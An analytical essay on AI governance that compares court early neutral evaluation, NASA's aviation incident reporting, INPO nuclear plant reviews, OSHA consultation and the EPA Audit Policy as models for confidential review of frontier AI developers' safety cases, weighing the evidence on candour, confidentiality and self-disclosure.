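The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California made early neutral evaluation a regular part of its work in 1988. Its advisory group later commissioned a study of hundreds of eligible cases filed between April 1988 and March 1992, and the court's *Annual Assessment of the Civil and Criminal Dockets* (1993) summarises the results. Of those surveyed, 67% of lawyers and 64% of parties were at least somewhat satisfied, and 84% of lawyers would choose the process again for at least some types of lawsuit. They ranked contract cases highest and patent cases lowest, which is discouraging for using the procedure in technical fields.

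About 35% of parties said their case settled in the evaluation or because of it. Around 40% of lawyers and parties thought the process reduced their costs, and a similar share thought it increased them. Among those who reported savings, lawyers estimated an average of $47,000 and parties $44,000. Among those who reported added costs, the averages were $3,300 and $5,900. These are participants' own estimates and they varied widely, so a few large savings could account for much of the difference.

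Participants most valued gaining a better understanding of the other side's view of the case. The parties therefore learned something from each other, but they did not necessarily reveal damaging facts, because a plaintiff can teach a defendant a great deal by presenting its strongest evidence well.

The study attributed 35% of the satisfaction level to who the evaluator was. The only other factor clearly linked to success was how strongly a judge endorsed the process and encouraged the parties to take it seriously. A similar scheme for AI developers might therefore depend heavily on a few good evaluators, and on a regulator that supports it without seeing what happens in the evaluations.

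Two of the researchers, Joshua Rosenberg and Jay Folberg, published a fuller account in 1994. Wissler (2004), in *The Effectiveness of Court-Connected Dispute Resolution in Civil Cases*, reports that theirs was the only one of four studies of neutral evaluation to assign eligible cases at random. They also used questionnaires, interviews and focus groups, and observed sessions. However, most of the results Wissler takes from their study are participants' opinions, and opinions about costs are less reliable than cost records, even when cases are assigned at random. The comparison may also have been diluted, because many assigned cases never had a session. In 1992 the court assigned 343 cases to evaluation and held 173 sessions.

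Evaluators did not always give the kind of opinion that the rules now describe. They reported assessing each side's strengths and weaknesses in 80% of cases, but predicting the trial result in only 45%. Lawyers were more satisfied when the evaluator prepared for longer, gave an assessment and spent less time in private meetings, and when the lawyers cooperated more during the session. Cooperation is the closest thing to candour in Wissler's results, but a lawyer can cooperate on dates and documents without disclosing a damaging email.

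Congress required an independent evaluation of a wider set of court reforms, and the research organisation RAND carried it out. *An Evaluation of Mediation and Early Neutral Evaluation Under the Civil Justice Reform Act* (Kakalik, Dunworth and colleagues, 1996) examined programmes in six federal districts, not including Northern California. According to a summary by RSI, a group that collects research on dispute resolution in the courts, the study found no strong statistical evidence that the programmes affected how long cases lasted, what they cost, or whether lawyers found the handling of their cases satisfactory and fair. The programmes did appear to make a monetary settlement more likely.

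Four of the six districts used mediation, and in each the researchers compared 150 mediated cases with 150 others. Samples of this size can miss real effects. If mediation raised the share of cases with some good outcome from 50% to 60%, a comparison this size would more often than not fail to reach the usual standard of statistical significance. The result therefore rules out very large effects more convincingly than modest ones.

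| Programme | Who led the sessions | Comparison | Main results | Measure of candour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northern California | Volunteer lawyers | Random assignment | About two-thirds satisfied; 35% of parties credited it with a settlement | None reported, but the study covered lawyers' cooperation |
| RAND, neutral evaluation by lawyers | Volunteer lawyers | Cases that a magistrate judge managed without an evaluation | Slightly fewer trials and fewer motions; no difference in time or cost | None reported |
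| RAND, neutral evaluation by judges | Magistrate judges who supervised the exchange of evidence | Older cases, but the court changed other procedures at the same time | No reliable comparison | None reported |
| RAND, mediation in four districts | Volunteer or paid mediators | Random in two districts, matched cases in two | No difference in lawyers' hours or fees; cases took longer in one district | None reported |

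None of these studies seems to have measured candour, and settlement and satisfaction are poor substitutes for it. Suppose a plaintiff hides a damaging email, the evaluator gives an opinion in the plaintiff's favour and the defendant pays a generous sum. The case has settled quickly and both sides may be satisfied, so any of the studies would count the session as a success. A very frank session could end without a settlement if one side learned how weak its opponent's case was.

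RAND's researchers studied two neutral evaluation programmes whose evaluators differed in their power over the parties. In one, the evaluators were volunteer lawyers. In the other, they were magistrate judges who were already supervising the exchange of evidence in the same case. Wissler reports that 46% of lawyers in the first programme and 41% in the second thought evaluation had improved the relationship between the parties, but the programmes differed in too many other ways for this small gap to mean much. If the researchers had also counted how many damaging facts each side volunteered, they would have had rare evidence from real disputes on whether people are franker with an evaluator who has no power over them.

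### Opponents, verdicts and people who are not in the room

A court evaluator can form a useful opinion in an afternoon partly because each party has an opponent who wants to prove it wrong. If a plaintiff leaves out an awkward email, the defendant may have a copy. In a safety review, nobody outside the company knows if the developer has left out a test rerun with worrying results. The evaluator has to do the checking that an opponent would do in court, which is likely to take weeks.

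Hiding something from a court evaluator may also gain a party very little. Later in the lawsuit, its opponent can demand documents and question witnesses under oath, which Brazil notes can turn up surprises. A lawyer who expects a damaging email to come out anyway has less to lose by mentioning it early. So if parties are frank with court evaluators, the reason may be the compulsory disclosure that follows rather than the evaluator's lack of power. An AI developer may never face such disclosure.

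In a lawsuit, the opponent and the judge are different people, so Rule 5-12 can let the opponent hear everything said in the session while keeping it from the assigned judge. An AI regulator often has both roles, since it challenges the developer's claims and then decides whether to penalise the developer. A safety scheme could invite the regulator to the session as the opponent, but the developer would then have to admit any weaknesses in its safety case to the body that may fine it. Without the regulator, nobody in the room has a reason to contradict the developer.

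The regulator's absence would also change the effect of Brazil's compromise, under which a party may use an evaluator's reasoning without naming the evaluator. The compromise is fairly harmless in court, because both sides attend the session and either can repeat the parts that help it. Without the regulator present, a developer could pass on only the favourable parts of an opinion, and the regulator would never know. A safety evaluator should probably insist that the developer disclose either the whole opinion or none of it.

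The evaluator in a lawsuit also tries to predict a verdict. Brazil counts an opinion as wrong if it mispredicts the outcome, or if missing or changing information makes its analysis flawed. The regulator's decision is the wrong standard for a safety case. An evaluator who knows that the regulator rarely questions claims about cyberattacks could correctly predict that it will approve a dangerous model, which might be useful to the developer but would not make anyone safer.

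Brazil describes assessing a lawsuit as "best professional guessing" about how judges and jurors will react, which supports his view that early opinions should stay confidential. Parts of a safety case involve less guessing. If an evaluator reports that a model broke into a test network, others with access to the same version can repeat the test. The risk that an early opinion will be wrong is therefore a weaker reason for confidentiality when the opinion reports a test result than when it forecasts how people will use the model.

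The most important difference is who bears the consequences. When two companies settle a contract dispute by compromising, they mostly pay for any mistake themselves, so the increase in monetary settlements that RAND found may well be a good thing. A developer and a regulator could also compromise, for example by agreeing on half of the safeguards the regulator wanted, but other people would bear the remaining risk.

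The court's rules make little provision for people outside the evaluation. A commentary on mediation, which the rules ordinarily apply to evaluation as well, gives threats of death or serious injury as an example of when the need for disclosure might outweigh confidentiality. Such threats are presumably rare in contract and patent cases, but the possibility that people will die is often the main subject of a frontier AI model's review. A scheme that copied Rule 5-12 would therefore often have to weigh disclosure against confidentiality.

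## Safety reviewers kept apart from the enforcer in other industries

In the United States, pilots, nuclear power companies and small employers can discuss safety problems with a reviewer that cannot fine them, although a separate regulator can. These arrangements have run for decades with careers and businesses at stake. They differ mainly in what information the reviewer withholds from the regulator.

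| | Aviation reporting | Nuclear plant evaluation | Workplace consultation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | NASA, the space agency | An institute that the power companies own | Consultants working for the states |
| What the reviewer can do | Warn others about a hazard | Criticise a company in front of its peers | Advise, and report an employer that leaves a serious hazard uncorrected |
| What the regulator does not get | The reporter's name | A copy of the evaluation, or permission to base action on it | The employer's name and the consultant's file |
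| What the regulator still learns | The hazard itself | The evaluation's contents, because its inspectors read it | Serious hazards that the employer refuses to fix |
| What participants gain | Relief from some penalties | Advice, and standing among their peers | Free advice, and sometimes fewer inspections |

### Why pilots would not report to their regulator

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia while approaching Dulles Airport, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake at the same place and narrowly survived. United warned its own pilots, but according to NASA's *ASRS: The Case for Confidential Incident Reporting Systems*, no system existed for warning other airlines.

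The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) writes the safety rules for American aviation and punishes people who break them. In May 1975 it set up a reporting scheme and promised a limited waiver of discipline to anyone who reported an incident promptly. Reynard, who directed the scheme that replaced this one, recounts in *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* that people in aviation still had misgivings about giving sensitive information to the body that enforced the rules.

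Pilots had some reason for their doubts. Eisenbraun (1980), in *The Aviation Safety Reporting System*, describes an earlier FAA scheme for reporting near misses, which ran from 1968 to 1971 and also offered immunity. The FAA withdrew the immunity after about a year, and the number of reports fell so far that the agency abandoned the scheme.

The 1975 scheme received no reports in its first six months, according to AOPA's *Safety through confidentiality*, which draws on an interview with Linda Connell, another former director of the program that replaced the scheme. Connell recalled that the Air Line Pilots Association told the FAA that the agency could not be the one to receive the information. The FAA therefore asked NASA, which does aviation research but cannot discipline pilots, to take over. NASA opened the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) on 15 April 1976.

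NASA received 1,464 reports in the first quarter, or nearly 500 a month, according to *NASA aviation safety reporting system* (Billings, Lauber and colleagues, 1976). Eisenbraun puts the increase at about tenfold, which would mean the FAA had been getting around 50 a month rather than zero. The two accounts may cover different periods, but both describe a very large rise.

This comes closer than the laboratory experiments to testing whether it matters who receives the information. The FAA had already offered a waiver before the move, so the waiver alone cannot explain the rise. But the move changed two things at once. Reports now went to NASA, which could not punish anyone, and NASA promised to hide reporters' names from the FAA, which could. If NASA had passed every name to the FAA, its inability to punish reporters would probably not have reassured them.

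The big pilots' and controllers' organisations also agreed to recommend the new scheme to their members after the FAA agreed to keep references to individual airlines and aircraft models out of the database. Their endorsement, which the FAA had failed to win for its own scheme, may have caused some of the increase.

### How NASA removes the names

The reporting form has a detachable strip with the reporter's name and contact details. Two analysts screen each report within five working days, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, and may phone the reporter to clarify something. NASA then returns the strip as proof of filing and deletes its own record of the name, address and time of filing. Analysts remove identifying details from the report, and NASA destroys the original. In the public database, a real airport appears as "ZZZ".

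Once NASA has deleted the reporter's name, it can no longer reveal it, even under a court order. This protects the reporter better than a promise of confidentiality would, but it also means that nobody can ask the reporter follow-up questions.

The regulator can still act on what it learns. Eisenbraun describes a pilot flying towards Las Vegas on a moonless night. Controllers cleared the pilot down to 3,500 feet and then gave a new heading. The pilot asked at least three times for the minimum safe altitude before learning that it was 4,800 feet. NASA had already received a similar report, so it alerted the FAA, which changed its procedures there without needing either pilot's name.

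NASA can pass on warnings about a hazard but has no authority to correct it. In the first quarter it sent 130 alerts and received responses to 108. Action was under way on 70 of those, according to Billings and colleagues.

The scheme keeps reports of close calls confidential, but not reports of accidents or crimes. NASA forwards those, with the reporter's name, to accident investigators or the Justice Department, and tells the reporter it has done so. This rule was fairly easy to write for aviation because the law defines an accident. A frontier AI developer and its evaluator could argue for weeks about whether a model's escape from a test environment was an accident or a close call.

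### How much relief pilots need

Reynard distinguishes two kinds of protection. "Use immunity" means that the FAA cannot use a report, or anything derived from it, to punish someone. "Transactional immunity" is much more generous, because a person who reports escapes the penalty even if the FAA learns of the violation another way. For example, if an air traffic controller sees a pilot enter the wrong airspace and tells the FAA, the pilot can still avoid a fine or suspension by showing that they filed a report with NASA.

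Pilots currently qualify for this relief only if the violation was inadvertent and did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence. They must also have had no FAA violation in the previous five years and must file a report within ten days of the violation, or of when they learned or should have learned of it. Even then, the FAA can record the violation, which would count against them next time.

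The original waiver was broader. In the first three years, one report protected everyone involved in an incident, and the FAA stopped investigating when it learned of a report. In 1979 the FAA's head, Langhorne Bond, tried to end the waiver while keeping reporters anonymous. He told Congress that the agency had completed 324 enforcement actions against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977 but had been unable to take 116 others because of the waiver. He complained that at least one airline had handed its pilots blank forms and told them to file whenever they might have come close to a violation.

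John Burton, who chaired the House subcommittee overseeing the FAA, thought Bond was blaming the waiver for the agency's own mistakes. Burton found that about 28% of the halted actions failed because the FAA did not ask NASA within 45 days whether a report existed. He attributed another 40% to faulty FAA equipment or procedures. The two sides compromised in 1979 by keeping the waiver for the person who files but not for everyone else involved.

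Reporting grew anyway. NASA received more than 5,000 reports a year before the change, about 32,000 a year two decades later according to *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System* (1997), and 106,087 in 2023. The scheme evidently did not need the broadest version of the waiver to survive. The growth had other causes too, since people can now file online, and airlines' own reporting schemes, in which the FAA takes part, send NASA copies of their reports.

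Reynard thought a scheme like this could conceivably start without relief from penalties, but a ban on using the reports as evidence was essential. The ASRS record is consistent with this judgement but does not prove it, because reporters have always had some relief from penalties as well. For an AI evaluation, a ban on using the evaluation as evidence would be easier to grant than a lower fine, since the regulator could still bring any case it could build from its own evidence.

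### What the aviation reports show about candour

By the mid-1990s NASA had received about 297,000 reports, and more than 70% of them described human errors. Reynard found that most reporters were frank about their own mistakes, but the 70% also includes reports of other people's mistakes. Bond told Congress that an observer or third party had reported six out of ten incidents involving human error.

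AOPA's figures are more informative about reporters' motives. About 42% of reports do not involve breaking a rule, so those reporters had no penalty to escape. They volunteered hazards that nobody had asked them about, a kind of candour the student experiments could not measure.

Nobody knows what share of incidents goes unreported, and NASA acknowledges that voluntary reports are not a representative sample of them all. If pilots had 1,000 close calls one year and reported 20% of them, then had 800 the next year and reported 30%, the number of reports would rise from 200 to 240 even though flying had become safer. A count of AI developers' disclosures would be just as ambiguous.

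People who report may also be more careful than those who don't. Eisenbraun notes that in the late 1970s, reports from general aviation (most flying outside the airlines and the military) came mainly from professionally flown, sophisticated aircraft. Pilots who flew by sight in fair weather reported less, so NASA learned less about the weather problems they face. The five-year rule adds to this bias because a pilot with a recent violation gains no relief by reporting another.

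Secrecy has harmed the public less here than in most schemes. Anyone can search NASA's database of reports, although AOPA says it includes only about 7% of those received. The database omits company names, so a passenger can read about exhausted crews without learning which airline employs them. NASA's independence has also made it harder for the FAA to withhold bad news. A pilots' magazine that Eisenbraun quotes described the agency as "steaming" over an ASRS report that contradicted its projections of near-collisions.

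Removing names works in aviation because hundreds of thousands of people fly or control aircraft in the United States. Only a handful of companies build frontier AI models, and a safety case describes one of them in detail, so the regulator would recognize the developer even with its name deleted. The aviation model better suits reports from individual engineers, especially if an outside body collected them from many companies and passed on the common patterns. An engineer who learned that a colleague had quietly repeated a test with better tools could then report the practice without identifying the colleague or the company.

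### The nuclear industry evaluates itself

After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, a presidential commission concluded that meeting legal requirements was not enough to make plants safe and recommended that the industry set and police its own higher standards. Nuclear companies responded by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which sends teams to evaluate every American nuclear plant. *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (Gallier, 2026) reports that INPO has a staff of 300, plus about 60 people on loan from the industry.

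INPO has no legal authority over the plants. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses them, inspects them and can fine them. INPO is also less independent than the neutral evaluator of an AI safety case would need to be, because its board consists of executives from the companies it evaluates. The NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* describes a council, drawn mainly from outside the industry, that INPO added to bring in other views, but the council only advises.

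INPO's influence comes largely from the companies' chief executives. They meet several times a year and must attend the session on plant evaluations, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). An executive whose plant has done badly must therefore face peers who know about it. Michael Morris, who chaired the power company AEP, said he always knew what was happening at its nuclear station but was less sure about two of its coal-fired units.

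INPO cannot fine a company, but its evaluations can still cost the company money. INPO sends them to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which the utilities sponsor and which insures their property and the cost of replacement power. The GAO, which audits federal programmes for Congress, describes this arrangement in *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991). An insurer that reads a critical evaluation can ask for improvements or a higher premium.

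### An enforcer that may read but not keep

The barrier between INPO and the NRC is unusual. In 1991 NRC inspectors stationed at each plant had to read INPO's evaluation of it, record that they had done so and check that the company had reported all significant safety issues to the NRC. But they could not take the evaluation away, copy it or base regulatory action on it. If an evaluation raised a question that could substantially affect safety in the short term, the NRC could ask the company what it was doing about the problem. NRC staff told the GAO that they could not recall an evaluation that had led them to do this.

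INPO officials told the GAO that distributing its reports more widely would make companies and their staff less open. They argued that a company that feared public criticism would become defensive and aim to meet the minimum requirements instead of pursuing excellence. The GAO reported these claims without testing them. INPO had an interest in keeping its reports private, but its officials also knew well how plant staff behaved during evaluations.

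This argument has a limit that matters for AI. The law already required plants to report significant safety problems to the NRC, so INPO's confidentiality could not keep those problems from the regulator. It mainly protected a company's admissions that it fell short of INPO's standards, which were higher than the law's. A company could more safely admit to sloppy maintenance records, but confidentiality did little for one that wanted to admit breaking the rules. A confidential AI evaluator working alongside strict reporting duties might similarly hear a lot about poor practice but little about violations.

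Until August 1990, the NRC largely let each inspector decide whether to read an INPO evaluation. It made reading compulsory after a congressional subcommittee complained that nobody had reviewed certain INPO reports about the Seabrook plant in New Hampshire before the NRC licensed it for full power. If plant staff had been speaking freely because they thought the NRC was not reading the evaluations, INPO's teams should have heard fewer admissions after the change, which INPO could check in its own files.

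### Peer pressure or the regulator behind it

Claims Journal credits INPO's success to the chief executives' involvement and tough private reviews rather than federal authority or penalties. The companies may well agree. But the NRC has had the power to fine or close plants throughout INPO's history, so INPO's record cannot show how peer pressure would work without a regulator.

Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the best-known academic study of INPO, gives the regulator a larger role. The title refers to the companies' shared fate after Three Mile Island, when an accident at one badly run plant could turn the public and the government against all of them. Each company therefore had reason to care how the others behaved, but Rees thought INPO still needed the NRC in the background for companies that did not respond to their peers.

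The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) had criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting the changes it wanted. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the plant to shut down after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO seems to have understood the plant's problems well enough, so its lack of influence was more to blame than any lack of candour from the plant. An AI developer could likewise give an evaluator full and honest answers and still release the model unchanged.

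Peer pressure would probably be weaker among AI developers. In the 1980s most American power companies had a monopoly in their own area and lost little by sharing what they knew. AI developers compete for the same customers and staff, and may benefit when a rival is embarrassed. They do share some of the nuclear companies' risk, because a disaster at one developer could bring strict rules for all. This shared risk might persuade them to fund a common evaluator, but they would be less likely than the nuclear companies to show each other their weaknesses at a meeting of chief executives.

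Self-selection is less of a problem in the nuclear case than in aviation, because INPO covers every American nuclear station and even the worst-run plants cannot opt out. But researchers therefore have no unevaluated plants for comparison. If plants became safer after 1979, INPO, stricter NRC rules and experience could all have contributed.

### What the public did not hear

The GAO found that INPO's secrecy sometimes kept safety information from the public. When a fault at one plant might affect others, the NRC normally publishes a notice. Over two years it issued around 180 notices, but in about 12 other cases it decided not to issue one because INPO had already warned the industry privately. One of these cases concerned relief valves that workers had set incorrectly at three plants. Plants had to report individual incidents, so the public could often find the facts of each one, but might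 not have learned that the same thing could happen elsewhere. The GAO recommended that the NRC publish its notices whether or not INPO had already covered the subject.

A private reviewer can also lead the regulator to look less closely. In 1982 the NRC cut its special inspections of how well plants were managed, from ten in 1981 to between three and six a year, because INPO was doing similar work. However, the GAO found no evidence that the NRC was using INPO's evaluations in place of its own inspections in 1991.

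The NRC later ended those management inspections for another reason. It had carried out one at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in 1984, but a series of equipment failures and operator errors still disabled part of the plant's cooling system. The NRC then switched to inspections that examined the equipment itself. NRC staff had considered INPO's evaluations similar to the old inspections, only more comprehensive, so a regulator that relied on INPO might have missed the same problems. An AI regulator could make this mistake if it trusted a neutral evaluator's review of a developer's procedures and nobody also tested the model.

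### A workplace consultant with a duty to refer

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) inspects workplaces and fines employers who break safety rules. State agencies and universities run a free consultation service for smaller businesses, separately from OSHA's inspectors, and OSHA pays most of the cost. An employer invites a consultant, who walks through the workplace, identifies hazards and suggests how to correct them. The consultant cannot issue citations or fines.

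Federal regulations ordinarily keep the employer's identity and the consultant's file from OSHA's inspectors. An employer that OSHA later inspects does not have to show the inspector the consultant's report. While a consultant's visit is in progress, OSHA also delays routine inspections, though not those that follow a death, a complaint or a report of imminent danger. Small employers with especially good safety programmes can earn a temporary exemption from routine inspections.

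In return, the employer must remove any imminent danger immediately and correct every serious hazard by a date agreed with the consultant. The consultant can extend the deadline, but if the employer still fails to act, the consultant must notify OSHA's enforcement staff, who decide whether to pursue the case. The consultant's advice on serious hazards is therefore not purely advisory, although revealing a hazard does not by itself trigger a referral.

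This condition changes which problems an employer will want a consultant to see. In the earlier example, the fine is 100 and the chance of detection is 20%. If an employer knows about a dangerous machine that would cost 40 to make safe, it expects to lose 20 in fines by keeping quiet. If it invites a consultant who notices the machine, it must spend 40 or face a referral. An employer that thinks only about money will not call. It might have called an adviser with no duty to refer, but it could then have ignored the advice and left its workers in danger.

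The scheme makes employers fix what consultants find, which leaves them somewhat less candid. That is probably a good trade for a factory, because a consultant can see an unguarded blade without the owner's help. Losing candour would do more harm with an AI safety case, where the evaluator may never find a damaging test result unless the developer mentions it.

OSHA's programme deals with secrecy by telling the people most at risk. The employer must post the consultant's list of serious hazards where workers can see it until the hazards are corrected. Workers can then avoid a dangerous machine, or complain to OSHA if nothing changes. The people at risk from a frontier AI model may be anywhere, so nobody could warn them without making the findings public. The closest equivalent might be to tell the developer's staff about every serious finding, which would make it harder for managers to hide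 one.

Simply comparing injury rates would be a poor test of whether consultation works, because employers choose to take part. Those who invite a consultant may already care more about safety than those who do not. Others may call because they have had a bad year. If a factory that averages four injuries a year happens to have eight, calls a consultant and then returns to four, the visit will appear to have halved its injuries even if it achieved nothing. A fairer test would randomly choose which of the employers requesting a visit got one first, then compare injuries while the others waited.

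A rule like OSHA's could work for AI if "correcting" a hazard included restricting the model. There may be no known way to stop a model from helping with cyberattacks, but its developer can still delay the release, limit who has access or remove the tools that make it dangerous. The developer could then disclose a flaw it cannot repair and avoid automatic referral to the regulator. For a company racing its competitors, though, a delay could easily cost more than the fine.

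## Disclosure to bodies that can punish

Companies also report their own violations to agencies that can fine them. Since 1995 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has offered smaller penalties to companies that do this. Nearly 28,000 facilities had reported violations by 2020, according to EPA figures quoted in EHS Daily Advisor. Companies may therefore disclose problems to an evaluator even if it can punish them. But most of the violations they reported in the policy's early years were minor, and several studies find that companies were more likely to report if inspectors had visited recently.

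### What the EPA forgives

An EPA fine usually has two parts. The "gravity" part punishes the company according to how serious the violation was, and the "economic benefit" part takes back whatever the company saved by breaking the rule. Under the Audit Policy, as EPA (2021) summarises it, a company that meets nine conditions pays none of the gravity part.

*Should You Turn Yourself In?* (Stafford 2007) sets out the EPA's conditions for reducing a penalty. The company must find the violation through a systematic audit or compliance programme, not through a test the law already requires. It must tell the EPA within 21 days, before the agency announces an inspection or anyone gives notice of a lawsuit. It must repair the problem within 60 days, prevent a recurrence and cooperate. The same facility must not have had a similar violation in the past three years, and the violation must not have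 caused serious harm or broken an existing order. A company that meets every condition except systematic discovery still gets a 75% reduction. The EPA will also not recommend criminal prosecution of a company that acted in good faith if no actual harm has occurred.

The company still owes the economic benefit of its violation, so it cannot profit by skipping a costly precaution and confessing later. This partly answers an objection in *Profitable Misconduct* (Admati, Atkinson and Pfleiderer, 2025), which argues that where deterrence is weak, discounts for self-reporting can increase harm by making misconduct more profitable. The EPA's approach works only if the regulator can estimate the benefit. That is easy enough for a skipped laboratory test, but much harder when an AI developer has launched a model three months early by ignoring a bad result.

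### Mostly paperwork

The telephone company GTE had failed to notify authorities about batteries containing sulphuric acid at 229 of its sites. After GTE disclosed this, the EPA waived $2.38 million in fines and charged only the $52,264 that the company had saved by not complying. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004), in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, examined 137 Audit Policy cases from 1994 to 1999, covering about 3,400 violations. They found that failures to report or keep records, like GTE's, made up 91.5% of the violations that companies disclosed, but only 17.0% of those in the EPA's ordinary enforcement cases. Before any discount, the average fine was $5,674 per disclosed violation, compared with $17,800 per violation in the ordinary cases that the EPA handled itself and far more in those that went to court.

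Pfaff and Sanchirico also counted only one violation from each record, which kept a few enormous cases like GTE's from distorting the shares. Reporting failures still accounted for more than 70%.

The way the EPA calculates its discount may explain much of the pattern. Suppose the agency waives a share x of the fine and has a chance p of finding the violation by itself. As in Kaplow and Shavell's model, a company does better to disclose if the reduced fine is below the average cost of silence, which here means

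1 − x < p.

Whether confessing makes sense depends on the chance of detection and the share of the fine still owed after the waiver, not on the size of the fine. GTE owed only about 2% of its fine after the waiver, so confessing made sense if it thought the chance of detection was above 2%. Suppose instead that a factory saved so much by not installing pollution controls that 70% of its fine is economic benefit, which the waiver doesn't cover. It would confess only if it thought the chance of detection was above 70%.

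An AI regulator that copied this discount would probably receive many reports of late paperwork. A developer saves almost nothing by filing an incident report two weeks late, but it may earn a great deal by launching on schedule despite worrying results from a rerun of its safety tests. Waiving only the punitive part of the fine would give it little reason to disclose those results.

Pfaff and Sanchirico also offer explanations that they could not test. Companies might confess to small violations to distract the EPA from large ones. Paperwork failures may be cheaper to find. Private citizens can also sue polluters under some environmental laws, and a company's admission of illegal emissions helps their case more than its admission of a missing form. The ban on discounts for serious harm presumably discouraged some confessions too. The EPA says it refused a discount on that ground fewer than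 a dozen times in 25 years, but a company that expected a refusal would not have applied.

The comparison is also weak because inspectors look for illegal discharges and seldom visit telephone exchanges to count batteries. If most violations in the country are paperwork failures, companies could be disclosing a representative sample of what they find.

### Whether inspections bring confessions

*Coerced Confessions* (Short and Toffel 2008) used a large data set on the Audit Policy to study what leads facilities to disclose violations. Facilities were more likely to disclose if regulators had recently taken any of several enforcement measures against them, and if they had immunity from prosecution for what they disclosed. *Turning Themselves In*, an earlier paper from the same project, includes inspections, enforcement actions and narrowly targeted EPA campaigns among these measures. It also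 found that larger facilities disclosed more.

Stafford studied about 630,000 facilities that handle hazardous waste, nearly 90% of which had gone five years without an inspection. A typical uninspected facility had about a 2 in 10,000 chance of disclosing anything in a year. The chance was roughly twice as high for an otherwise similar facility that had been inspected in those five years. Inspections therefore seem to encourage disclosure, but it was rare even among inspected facilities.

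*Corporate Self-Policing and the Environment* reaches the opposite conclusion. It compares all 551 companies that used the Audit Policy between October 1998 and September 2000 with 551 randomly chosen companies that authorities had caught breaking environmental law in the same period, and finds no evidence that inspections and enforcement increase disclosure. The choice of comparison group may have hidden an effect, because companies usually get caught when somebody inspects them, so both groups may have had plenty of attention from regulators. An advantage of the design is that every company in it had a violation to disclose.

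Another problem for studies without that advantage is that inspectors choose where to go. Suppose every factory confesses to one in twenty of its violations, however much it fears punishment. If inspectors visit factories with forty violations and skip those with ten, the visited factories will confess to two violations each and the others will average half of one. Inspections would appear to quadruple disclosure even though they had no effect on it. Stafford controls for violations that regulators have already detected, but nobody can control for those that remain hidden. Even a real increase in disclosure may come from an inspector explaining a rule that the company had misunderstood, rather than from fear.

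The telephone industry shows how hard it is to separate the motives. Soon after the GTE settlement, ten other telecommunications companies reached agreements with the EPA over 1,300 violations at more than 400 facilities. They had just seen the agency keep its promise of leniency and learned that it knew what to look for in their buildings.

### Secrecy compared with immunity

State environmental audit laws allow a rare comparison between keeping a company's documents secret and reducing its punishment. During the 1990s many states gave companies an audit "privilege", which keeps their internal audits out of court. Some gave companies immunity from penalties for violations they reported and corrected, and many gave both.

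*Turning Themselves In* found some evidence that immunity increases disclosure and none that privilege does. Stafford similarly found that a typical facility was about twice as likely to disclose in a state with immunity, while privilege had no clear effect.

This counts against the idea that an information barrier can produce candour without other protections, but it is not a strong test of such a barrier. The EPA opposed these laws and threatened to take back regulatory authority from states that adopted them, so companies may have doubted that either protection would hold. Companies with privileged documents may also audit themselves more and repair what they find without telling anyone, which would benefit the environment without changing the number of disclosures. A barrier around a neutral evaluator also differs from these laws because the company has to talk to someone before the barrier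 protects anything.

### Whether the companies that confessed improved

Disclosing a violation does little good if the company doesn't change its behavior. Toffel and Short (2008), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, followed 688 facilities that had disclosed violations and compared them with about 19,300 that had not. They matched each discloser with facilities in the same industry that had the same numbers of inspections, violations and enforcement actions in each of the two previous years.

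After disclosing, facilities had 20% fewer accidental releases of toxic chemicals than the comparison group, or about 0.35 fewer a year for facilities that had previously averaged 1.7. Regulators also inspected them 17% less often. In the journal version, Toffel and Short (2011) report that the facilities' compliance with the law also improved.

The 2008 version found these benefits only among facilities with clean records for roughly the previous two years. Their accidental releases fell by 23%, compared with a statistically insignificant 7% at facilities with recent violations. The difference between the two groups was just short of statistical significance. Even so, a regulator or evaluator has reason to be wary when a developer with a bad record starts reporting its own faults.

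Matching can pair facilities with similar recorded characteristics, but it cannot show why one of them disclosed a violation. A conscientious new environmental manager, for example, might both disclose an old violation and reduce spills. The facilities also report their own accidental releases. Better auditing would probably lead them to notice and report more releases, in which case the true improvement would be larger than 20%. But a plant that became less honest in its reporting would appear cleaner.

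Companies can also use disclosure to avoid inspections. Stafford found that it reduced a facility's chance of inspection in the following year by four-fifths on average. For a typical facility with a poor record, the chance fell from about 15% to below 0.1%. Toffel and Short found no such reduction for facilities with poor records, but they studied air pollution instead of hazardous waste and followed facilities for up to five years. Stafford's result also rests on only about 300 facilities that disclosed. If she is right, a company with something to hide could make an inspection in the next year much less likely by reporting a few missing forms.

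EPA staff disagreed about how to interpret a company's disclosure of its own violations. One inspector told Toffel and Short that she would be less suspicious of a company that disclosed. Another said he would be more suspicious, because a facility that makes one mistake is probably making others. A former EPA lawyer said the agency tended to treat disclosures as a "red flag". The agency's official policy promised neither more inspections nor fewer, so a company could not be sure how an inspector would react.

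Short's later work on Clean Air Act facilities suggests that what happens after a company commits to policing itself also matters. In *Virtue or Else*, an article in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, she said that such companies comply better under certain conditions, and that monitoring them works better than warning them.

### Pilots who report to a panel with the regulator on it

Aviation provides a more direct test of whether the regulator has to be excluded. Under an Aviation Safety Action Program, an airline, the FAA and usually a union agree in writing on how they will treat employees who report their own mistakes. A committee with one member from each reviews every report and decides whether it qualifies for protection and what should follow, such as extra training for the pilot or a change in the airline's procedures. If the members cannot agree about an apparent violation,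 the FAA's member decides.

A pilot whose report qualifies faces no fine or suspension from the FAA, and the airline may not use the report to discipline the pilot. The protection does not cover crimes, drug or alcohol use, falsification or deliberate disregard for safety. A pilot who refuses the training can lose the protection.

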